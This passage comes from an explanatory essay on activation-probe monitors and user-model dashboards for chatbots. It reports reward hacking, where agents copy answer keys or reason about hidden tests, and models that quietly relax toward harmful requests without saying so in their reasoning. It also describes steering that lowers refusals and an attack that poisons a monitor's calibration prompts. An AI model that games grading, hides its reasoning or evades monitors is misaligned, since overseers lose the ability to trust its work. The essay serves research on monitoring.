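$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

A warning light that wrongly comes on for 1% of replies would come on at least once in 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies. At 5% per reply, it would do so in 64% of them. Errors within one conversation are probably correlated, which would lower these figures.

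Designers also need enough harmless examples to set a strict threshold. Suppose they set it at the highest reading among $m$ independent harmless conversations. If a threshold has a true false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance that all $m$ readings fall below it is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most $\alpha$, they need this chance to be no more than 0.05. That takes 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most even 10%.

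### When the company updates the model

A probe can become less accurate when its model is updated, because the update can change the activations that the probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals, then kept them fixed while altering two small models. Storing the models' numbers less precisely to save memory lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Further training lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

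New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present, but along a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by learning a map between the old and new models' activations, much as researchers do to move a probe to a different model. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, though the standard was fairly lenient. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70.

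A probe can also become unusable while its AUROC stays the same. In the earlier example, the positive examples had readings of 7, 5 and 3, the negative ones had 4, 2 and 0, and a threshold of 4.5 gave no false alarms. If an update adds 2 to every reading, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but at the same threshold the probe now flags one of the three negatives.

Shire and Kim measured this effect in 18 comparisons of publicly available models before and after an update. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false-alarm rate had at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.006 in any of those eleven comparisons. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be correct for a behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000.

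The company can fix this simply by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Learning a map between the old and new activations restored the rate much less reliably, even though it preserved the AUROC.

However, the stored prompts need protection. If an attacker slips ten harmful prompts with very high readings into a set of 1,000, those ten can become the 1% that the new threshold flags. In Shire and Kim's tests of this attack, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

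### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaming a task's grading instead of doing the task, for example by copying an answer key. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), it occurred in 50% to 96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for agents. Its examples include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so the term covers more than sabotaging the grading.

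Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the mean difference over simple synthetic examples of code, so no one had to judge long agent transcripts to produce the labels. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts with the highest readings. One described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a neural network that cheated at converting aerial photographs to maps by hiding information in the image.

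These texts are very different from the synthetic code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a coding pattern. But the highest readings don't show how often harmless work produces a moderately high reading, which determines the number of false alarms. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

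Base rates are much less of a problem here. If half of all attempts contain reward hacking, a probe that flags 95% of those attempts and 1% of the others will be right in 99% of its alerts. Developers could use such alerts to pause a training run or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

Linear probes are also attractive because they take little compute. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds only a dot product for each token it reads. For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, that is about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while a separate judge model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion per token. Goodfire calls judging every transcript with a second language model slow and prohibitively expensive.

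*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in simulated household and shopping tasks where shortcuts were available. It found that models trained to cheat also cheated in these tasks, especially when they could easily score without doing the work. A monitor therefore needs to consider the situation as well as the activations.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders as gauges

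A probe can pick up accidental features of its training examples, so a detector that needs no labelled examples might be preferable. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*) tested individual neurons in openly available models for this purpose. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

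A neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active, and that vector can be used to steer the model. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. A neuron is therefore a reasonable first way to detect a concept that has no dataset, though measuring its error rate still requires labelled examples.

Sparse autoencoders offer a larger choice of ready-made features, which researchers hoped would generalise better than directions fitted to a particular dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including under difficult training conditions, and found no overall improvement. The features also generalised poorly to different kinds of text. The paper cites another study in which they outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related data, but that study combined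 features from many tokens and compared them with probes that used only one token.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked at whether a model represents a question as answerable from a given passage. On familiar material, the best sparse autoencoder features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On new material, a few features matched the probe or did well where it failed, but others did not. A designer would need labelled examples of the new material to know which feature to trust.

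Readability may be a better reason than accuracy to use such features. *GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from short logical rules, so that a person can see why an alert went off. In one example, its monitor was 95.49% accurate, compared with 89.44% for a probe on 16,000 sparse autoencoder features. The best ordinary activation probe was more accurate than either, but a user can't tell from its several thousand weights why it gave a particular reading.

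### Reading the activations or reading the text

Gao points out that a chatbot's activations can't contain information that is missing from the complete text, just as an image classifier's layers can't add information to the pixels. A reader with unlimited ability could work out the activations by running the model. Real readers have limits, so a probe may still be more accurate or use fewer resources than any available judge of the text.

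Some comparisons strongly favour probes. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, combined readings from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to detect false statements in AI-written text. On the HaluEval benchmark, their detector was 93.8% accurate, while GPT-4o, reading the text, was 65.2% accurate. On another benchmark, FAVA, their detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

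The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because Beaglehole and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled examples from each benchmark, about 12,000 for HaluEval, whereas GPT-4o only received a prompt. A trained detector can learn any feature that distinguishes a benchmark's false answers, including their style. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same labels. On some earlier tasks, even classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as probes. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The same doubts apply to the preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), where activation probes beat GPT-4o mini and other judges at recognising harmful requests.

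Kramár and colleagues' comparison is more demanding because every test set differed from the training data. The table shows their chosen probe, the simple linear probe and three Gemini models that judged the prompts. The weighted error combines all of their tests and gives a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack.

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
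|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Chosen probe | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

The chosen probe performed almost as well as the two better judges at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it did much worse than Flash on attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The simple linear probe, the kind a dashboard would most likely use, came last.

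The probe and Flash together had a lower error than either alone when the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, although the margins of error were wide. This arrangement suits a company that monitors millions of conversations. A dashboard could also ask a judge to check doubtful readings before it shows a warning.

Judges that read a model's text may lose some of their advantage over probes as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The text still determines the activations, but a judge would have to reconstruct the missing steps, while a probe can read the results of those steps directly if its designer has found the right direction.

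## What happens when users see and change a chatbot's model of them?

In 2024, Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory at Harvard tested the dashboard proposal on people for the first time. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype, TalkTuner. It uses probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's activations, and shows the readings next to an ordinary chat window. Users can change any of the four and have the chatbot answer again. Most of the 19 participants enjoyed using it, and some found biases that the researchers had not expected. But the readings were often wrong, especially for women.

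### Probes trained on invented users

TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot from Meta. To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with people whose four attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user from an assigned group. There were four age groups, two genders, and three levels each of education and socioeconomic status. The researchers had also included non-binary users, but dropped that group because the generated conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

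As a check, GPT-4 guessed the users' groups from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't reliably judge education unless the user mentioned it. The invented users were therefore mostly recognisable, but this could be because all these models have learned the same stereotypes.

The gauges use *reading probes*. After the user's latest message, TalkTuner adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the model's input and reads the activation at the sentence's last token. The controls use *control probes*, which the researchers trained on activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers. They trained the two sets separately because earlier work had found that the most accurate probe is often not the best one for steering.

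A gauge can show an inference that the chatbot declines to state when asked. Asked directly about the user's gender, the chatbot declined to guess in 88% of conversations and was right in only 10%. When the researchers made it start its answer with an unfinished sentence about the user's gender, it was right in 86%, compared with 94% for the reading probe. In one example, the correct gender was the model's top prediction in its middle layers but disappeared in the last two.

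All of these figures come from invented users. To test the probes on real writing, Chen and colleagues gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the reading probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for women and men) of 85%, and the control probe had 70%. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports 89.5% accuracy on Reddit users' self-reported gender. The reading probes evidently learned more than the quirks of invented conversations. But Reddit comments differ from requests to a chatbot, and neither test covered age, education or socioeconomic status.

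### Changing the user model

To test whether the probes' directions affect the chatbot's replies, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. For each question they generated two replies, steering the model towards contrasting groups such as "adolescent" and "older adult" by adding the direction at the 20th to 29th layers. They then had GPT-4 match each reply to its group, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

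| Attribute | Reading accuracy, reading probe (%) | Reading accuracy, control probe (%) | Steering success, reading probe (%) | Steering success, control probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 91 | 80 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 95 | 93 | 97 |

The control probes were slightly less accurate at reading but steered better on every attribute. For gender, they succeeded 28 times against 24. A general disturbance to the model would not explain these results, because it would not enable GPT-4 to identify which reply was meant for whom. However, the test did not measure how good the replies were, and the researchers chose questions on which they expected an effect.

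Some changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. One question was a version of the Hawaii example from Viégas and Wattenberg's lecture, with a user who lives in Los Angeles. With socioeconomic status set to low, the chatbot again said, falsely, that there were no direct flights. When the researchers steered towards "some schooling" and asked about the central dogma of molecular biology, the chatbot gave a simpler explanation that compared DNA to a special book of instructions, but it also said incorrectly that a new cell makes a copy of itself called a protein. As they steered more strongly towards high status, the chatbot recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

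Steering may push the model further than any real user would. The follow-up therefore compares steering with telling the chatbot about the user, and reports the same effects on the output across 120 requests. It also measures both how a user's attributes change the reading and how a changed reading alters the reply. *What Kind of User Are You?* found directions for all four attributes in several openly available chatbots, so the user model is not unique to LLaMa2Chat.

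### Nineteen people and a dashboard

The 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men, all had a degree, and 16 were students or researchers. Each used a chatbot with no dashboard, with a dashboard that only showed its model of them, and with a dashboard that also had controls. They planned a holiday, an outfit for a friend's birthday party and an exercise routine while thinking aloud. Every gauge on the dashboard started at "unknown" and then showed the most likely group with a percentage. With the controls, participants could "pin" an attribute at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

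After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. (The researchers had not asked participants about their socioeconomic status.) This figure is hard to interpret because the participants were so similar. All 19 had been to college, and at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, which falls within the dashboard's "adult" group. A display that always showed "adult, female, college" would have been right about these people at least 82% of the time. The probes had no information about who was in the study, so their readings may still have been informative, but 78% accuracy on such a uniform group is weak evidence of that.

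The readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns. They improved steadily for men during the conversation and hardly at all for women. The probes misclassified three of the six women who had more than four turns. One asked for camping ideas, and another said she didn't own any dresses. The probes read both as men with some schooling. The reading for the third changed to male after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues warn that the difference in accuracy between men and women may not be statistically significant, but these mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

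Nearly half the participants found biased replies by changing the settings. One man asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an 8-day trip. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education level or socioeconomic status. Three people got more detailed answers with gender set to male. One woman asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking after it was told she was a girl.

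A single changed answer can suggest a bias but does not measure it. Steering can have side effects, such as less relevant text, and a user who sets an attribute cannot separate these from the way the chatbot treats real members of that group. A user who gets a shorter itinerary after changing an attribute would have to repeat the comparison on many requests to check for bias, and ideally also state their circumstances in words.

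The dashboard could raise or lower people's trust. Ten participants connected their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it had modelled them, and the controls helped because participants could correct its mistakes. But finding stereotypes often reduced trust. A woman who got better answers as a "male" said it felt as if there was "an extra filter" over the replies she would normally receive. If the chatbot does treat people differently, losing some trust in it is reasonable, so increased trust is not a good measure of a dashboard's success.

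### Privacy and discomfort

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven were concerned about privacy. Some worried about targeted advertising. One participant said that someone with a low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to select "low" by hand. A man said that misjudging a user's gender could hurt someone whose friends already mock him as feminine. Even so, one participant said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it", and participants strongly agreed that they would like to see it in future (an average of 6.1 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.0).

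Her preference makes sense if the chatbot infers these attributes anyway, but the dashboard turns a pattern of activations into a labelled profile that a company could store or sell. Chen and colleagues argue that steering protects privacy better than typing personal details into the chat, because it leaves the conversation unchanged. But this holds only if the company doesn't record the settings. A chatbot with a memory can also keep its inferences after a conversation ends. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024.

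Designers could reduce the discomfort by hiding sensitive gauges until the user asks for them. But this would remove some of the benefit, because eight participants were surprised by the user model or its accuracy and might never have thought to look.

The study covers one chatbot and a small, highly educated group, most of whom came from science or technology. Chen and colleagues randomised the tasks but do not mention randomising the order of the interfaces, so some of the preference for the dashboard may reflect novelty or practice. The study works well for collecting reactions and ideas, as they intended, but it can't show how common any of these reactions would be among ordinary users.

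### Wrong about the person, right about the chatbot

The man who planned the Maldives trip also asked the chatbot what to wear to a party. He hadn't mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting feminine clothes. He saw why on the dashboard: "it thinks that I'm a female," he said. "It's actually suggesting dresses." Although the dashboard showed the wrong gender, it accurately reflected how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times.

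For a dashboard, the second kind of accuracy matters more. If a Tesla's screen shows a pedestrian where there is none, the driver learns that the car has made a mistake and may brake for no reason. A screen that showed only the true surroundings would hide this. A gauge that correctly showed "male" while the chatbot recommended dresses would have been useless to this participant. The 78% accuracy figure combines the probes' errors with the chatbot's own errors about the user. Even a perfect gauge would show the chatbot's errors, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of the gauge alone.

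The dresses don't prove that the gauge was right, though. Once the chatbot has suggested dresses, those words are part of the conversation, and a probe could read "female" from them. The better test is to change the gender setting and see whether the suggestions change.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a method around this distinction in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They take real conversations and ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, with the options in different orders. They average the model's answer probabilities across these versions and call the result its *belief* about the user, which they can measure without knowing who the user really was.

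They then learn two matrices. For an activation $h$ at the end of the conversation, $A$ compresses its 4,096 numbers into 128, and $B$ adds the result to an activation $h'$ in a second copy of the model:

$$v = A h , \qquad h'_{\text{new}} = h' + B v .$$

The copy receives the multiple-choice question but not the conversation. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy's answers match those the original model gave after reading the conversation. All the copy's information about the user must therefore come from the 128 numbers in $v$.

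Holmov and colleagues compared this approach with probes trained in the usual way, on messages in which the user states an attribute or gives a stereotypical cue. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The usual probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on new messages of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the correct answer was the model's own belief. Probes trained on the model's beliefs scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same conversations.

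This is a serious concern for dashboards whose probes were trained on invented users, although the comparison favours the new probes because they were trained on the same kind of label used in the natural test. Many real conversations also contain few clues about the user, and the model's answer then mostly reflects a default. In the three models tested, the default user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. A gauge should distinguish this default from an inference about the person, as TalkTuner is meant to do by starting at "unknown".

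A multiple-choice answer is also only one piece of evidence about how a chatbot will treat someone. Kocielnik and colleagues found that steering a model's answers about its own caution was largely separate from steering its decisions, and a model's answers about users could be similarly separate from how it treats them. TalkTuner's reading probes have the same weakness, since they read the activation at the end of a sentence about the user that the chatbot would not normally write. The most direct test of a gauge is whether it predicts the chatbot's replies. By this standard, a gender gauge is accurate if it predicts whether the chatbot will suggest dresses.

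### Names, jobs and stereotypes

People rarely announce their gender or income to a chatbot, but they often mention a name or a job. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on four openly available models, using prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. The prompts also described other people, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to learn which person each attribute belonged to. The researchers then tested the probes on users who gave only indirect clues.

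In the French model Magistral, a first name alone was enough to predict the gender it usually indicates, with an AUROC of 0.989. Gender readings also shifted with occupation, in line with the real workforce. In Qwen3-14B, their rank correlation with the share of women in an occupation was 0.87. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 in the three larger models. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the gender readings also matched how often men and women appeared in each occupation in that data.

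These probes learned from explicit statements and still responded to implicit clues. This does not necessarily contradict Holmov and colleagues, because a short prompt that gives a name contains a stronger, more isolated cue than a long conversation about a spreadsheet, and the labels came from population statistics. A probe reading after the word "nurse" could also reflect the word's ordinary associations rather than anything the model has attributed to the user.

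Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that a chatbot may avoid stereotyping users openly but still do so indirectly. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more information. But when it had to choose between two occupations and its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male occupation 82.7% of the time. It did so considerably less often when the sport was associated with women. The researchers could not inspect GPT-5's activations, so this experiment does not show what caused the behaviour.

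Correcting the chatbot in words doesn't always help. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that, for several groups, inferences from stereotypical cues persisted even after users said they belonged to a different group. Steering with a linear probe towards the stated identity reduced the problem. Prompting usually controls a model at least as well as steering, but here a dashboard control that steers the model could help correct an inference that persisted after the user's statement.

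Users also may not find the inference in the chatbot's written reasoning. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which models recognised particular AI researchers. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests or reported less confidence about their own behaviour, but they rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

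### Intent and refusal

A chatbot's model of its user can also affect whether it refuses a request. In Llama-3.1-8B, Holmov and colleagues could predict refusals from a single reading of how benign or hostile the model took the user to be, with an AUROC of 0.94. Shifting this reading towards "benign" reduced refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Shifting the model's representation of the user's gender had no more effect than a random shift. An intent control would therefore be a poor feature to offer the public, but a gauge of intent could help developers find out why a chatbot refuses harmless requests.

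It isn't clear how many gauges such judgments need. Holmov and colleagues found that four of their attributes, including intent and trust in AI, pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides the user model into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each type of user corresponds to a small set of directions rather than one general direction. Readings along these directions also predict refusals. If this is right, a single "intent" gauge could give the same reading for two users whom the chatbot treats differently.

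### Removing the influence of one attribute

Some users may care less about correcting a chatbot's inference about their gender or race than about stopping it from affecting the chatbot's answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to do this for film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that ended with a request for five films and were identical except for cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users changed them in none, perhaps because the models' default user is already close to that group.

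In the conditions where recommendations changed in every model, the recommended films differed more when the activations differed more between the two conversations. The strongest correlation in any condition was 0.87. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes each cue produced alone. Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first identify the user's race or age. A model may recommend a film about Kwanzaa simply because of the conversation's topic.

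To remove one attribute's influence, they averaged the activation differences for its cues into a direction $v$ of length 1, after taking out the part shared with the other attribute. They then changed each activation to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary erasure, but the study used values up to $\alpha = 5$. If $v = (1,0)$, setting $\alpha = 5$ turns the activation $(3,4)$ into $(-12,4)$. This reverses the component along $v$ and makes it four times as large, so it is closer to steering away from the attribute than to removing it.

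Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model, a target attribute and a second attribute. Films associated with the target attribute became significantly less common in seven combinations, and in three of those, films associated with the second attribute were unaffected. The best result was in Mistral-7B, where the share of gender-associated films fell by 17 percentage points and the share of race-associated films hardly changed. In Qwen3-8B, an attempt to remove race also reduced the share of age-associated films by 10 points. The researchers chose the most effective strength for each combination after seeing the results, so the effects will probably be somewhat smaller in practice.

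At $\alpha = 5$, the method also changed Qwen's recommendations up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. That comparison measures how far the plots of the recommended films moved from those for the cued user. Any strong enough disturbance would move them, so the counts of associated films are better evidence. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

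Even perfect removal of an attribute would not always be desirable. Yan and colleagues point out that a child should probably get films suitable for children, and the man in the TalkTuner study would have welcomed stereotypically male clothing. Letting users choose when an attribute matters would suit both cases better than a permanent correction for everyone, although a child may not be the right person to make that choice.

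### Using a slider without understanding it

Few researchers have watched people use steering tools. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they corrected two errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Words printed over a picture made CLIP misclassify it, and replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job to one of lower status. Participants first saw which internal features had influenced the prediction, then got sliders to weaken or strengthen them.

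Both errors were easy to see, and all eight participants corrected them, usually by suppressing a feature. One fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. After using the sliders, six based their trust on how the model responded. Those who had expressed strong trust earlier had based it on how plausible the explanation seemed. Everyone got the sliders last, so practice may account for part of this change.

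Only one of the eight experts understood that the slider multiplied a feature's activation by a number between 0 and 2. Others thought that they were changing the model's weights or training it further. If experts misunderstand a slider, ordinary chatbot users probably will too. Users could easily make a similar mistake with TalkTuner's controls. Pinning "male" at 100% looks like setting the gauge, but the system adds a fixed amount of a different probe's direction, so the percentage doesn't measure how strongly they are steering.

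People can at least notice the effects of steering. Labarta and colleagues cite an experiment by Diallo and colleagues in which 190 participants rated text from a language model steered towards six emotions. Participants perceived stronger emotion as steering increased, but steering past a certain strength made the text less coherent. Three of the eight experts also worried that changing one feature would affect others. One suggested showing a side-effect score next to each slider so that users could decide whether a correction was worthwhile.

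## Do displays of a chatbot's traits help people judge its behaviour?

TalkTuner showed people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Two experiments at the MIT Media Lab tested the other half of the dashboard proposal, the system model, by displaying traits of the chatbot itself, such as empathy and sycophancy. In the larger experiment, people who saw the display gave the chatbot ratings closer to the displayed scores than people who didn't. The researchers measured accuracy against those same scores, so this doesn't show that the ratings were closer to how the chatbot behaved.

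### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot companion for emotional support. Each person wrote a *system prompt*, the instructions that set a chatbot's character before a conversation begins, and predicted the chatbot's traits on scales from 0 to 10. They then had ten minutes to chat with it and could revise the prompt as often as they liked. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, while the other 38 saw only a list of definitions.

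The chart's scores were computed from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of the system prompt. They covered 16 traits in eight pairs of opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. The trait "toxic" never registered for anyone's chatbot. On 11 of the other 15 traits, participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores. Participants expected their chatbots to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated.

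People's predictions still rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. They had a fair idea of which prompts would produce a more empathetic chatbot, and their predictions differed from the scores mostly in how much empathy they expected.

The size of participants' errors depends on how the researchers set the scale. They divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to maximise the trait. If a participant's prompt has a raw score of 4 and the highest is 10, the chart shows 0.4. A prediction of 8 out of 10, which converts to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, is then an overestimate. If the highest score were 6, the chart would show 0.67 and the same prediction would be slightly too low. Short prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting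 participants' coarse ratings may have exaggerated the errors.

Some scores also tracked their traits much better than others. To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. These levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn says that people have a blind spot for harmful traits like sycophancy in the chatbots they design, but for sycophancy the evidence rests on one of the weaker scores.

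### More trust, same designs

Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. After chatting, they trusted their chatbots more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7).

The evidence that the chart caused this difference is weak. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. Karny and colleagues list ten comparisons of survey answers, of which only this difference was significant.

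The chart did not change what people designed. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their prompt with the chart and 1.58 without it, and the final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. The task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable supportive companion. Pataranutaporn says in the interview that "transparency alone is not enough", but the chart did give one participant a useful warning. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise these, and the chatbot then told them something false.

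Greater trust is an improvement only if the chatbot deserves it. A chart can look scientific and reassure people even when its scores are poor. Of the eight experts whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed, three said their trust would depend on outside checks, and one wanted results for a full test set before relying on the tool. The second MIT experiment therefore measured *calibration*, which here means how closely people's ratings of a chatbot match a measurement of it.

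### From activations to a trait score

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) displayed six traits of a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four concern users' psychological safety (empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and romanticness) and two concern style (roboticness and sophistication).

The researchers found the direction $v$ for each trait in much the same way as a persona vector, by taking a mean difference from 400 answers that Llama gave under opposing system prompts. Their first directions for toxicity and sycophancy did badly in validation, partly because Llama refused many of the requests, so for these two traits they generated five times as many answers and filtered them with a stronger judge model.

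During a conversation, the score comes from the activation $a$ at the last token of the user's message, at layer 11:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} .$$

If $v = (2,1)$ and $a = (3,1)$, the dot product is 7 and the squared length of $v$ is 5, so the score is 1.4. Dividing by the squared length expresses the score in multiples of $v$, so a rise of 1 is as large as the gap between the average answer with the trait and the average answer with its opposite.

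To make the traits comparable, the researchers simulated conversations under system prompts that pushed each trait to its extremes. They divided positive scores by the highest score in those conversations and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the highest empathy score was 3.5, a score of 1.4 becomes 0.4, and the chart shows the chatbot as 40% "empathetic". A rescaled score of −0.3 would appear as 30% "unempathetic". Each score is a forecast of the next reply, based on the last token before it. The display can therefore update before the chatbot has written anything, but the score cannot take account of what the reply says.

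### Closer to the scores, and less confident

In the experiment, 246 participants each held two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and the other with a role-playing character instructed in its system prompt to be bold and opinionated. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart based only on the system prompt, and 80 to a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also had a panel that traced one trait over the conversation, and it highlighted the trait that had just changed most.

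Participants predicted the six traits after reading the system prompt and rated them again after the conversation. The main measure of error was

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} \big(r_t - \bar{s}_t\big)^2} ,$$

where $r_t$ is the participant's final rating for trait $t$ and $\bar{s}_t$ is the average score over the conversation, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. In the first conversation, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7.

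In the second conversation, the errors of people with either display were 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those of people without one ($d = -0.36$). If the errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The updated chart reduced errors by a similar amount compared with the fixed one ($d = -0.32$). The benefit occurred mostly in conversations with the role-playing character, whose scores changed more from message to message.

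Among people without a display, confidence in their own ability to predict the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale during the study, and trust in the chatbot rose by 0.27. Neither rose among people with a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display tempers overconfidence. The evidence is only suggestive, because they tested the change within each group but did not report a direct test of whether the changes differed between groups. The conclusion also fits poorly with the first experiment, where the group with the chart ended up with more trust than the group without the chart.

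### What the calibration result can show

People who can see a number tend to give ratings closer to it, whether or not the number is right. Suppose a chatbot's true level of empathy is 0.8 and a user rates it 0.8, but the display shows −0.4. If the user moves a quarter of the way towards the display, the new rating is 0.5. This would be recorded as an improvement in the experiment, because the error measured against the display has fallen from 1.2 to 0.9, even though the error measured against the true level has risen from 0 to 0.3.

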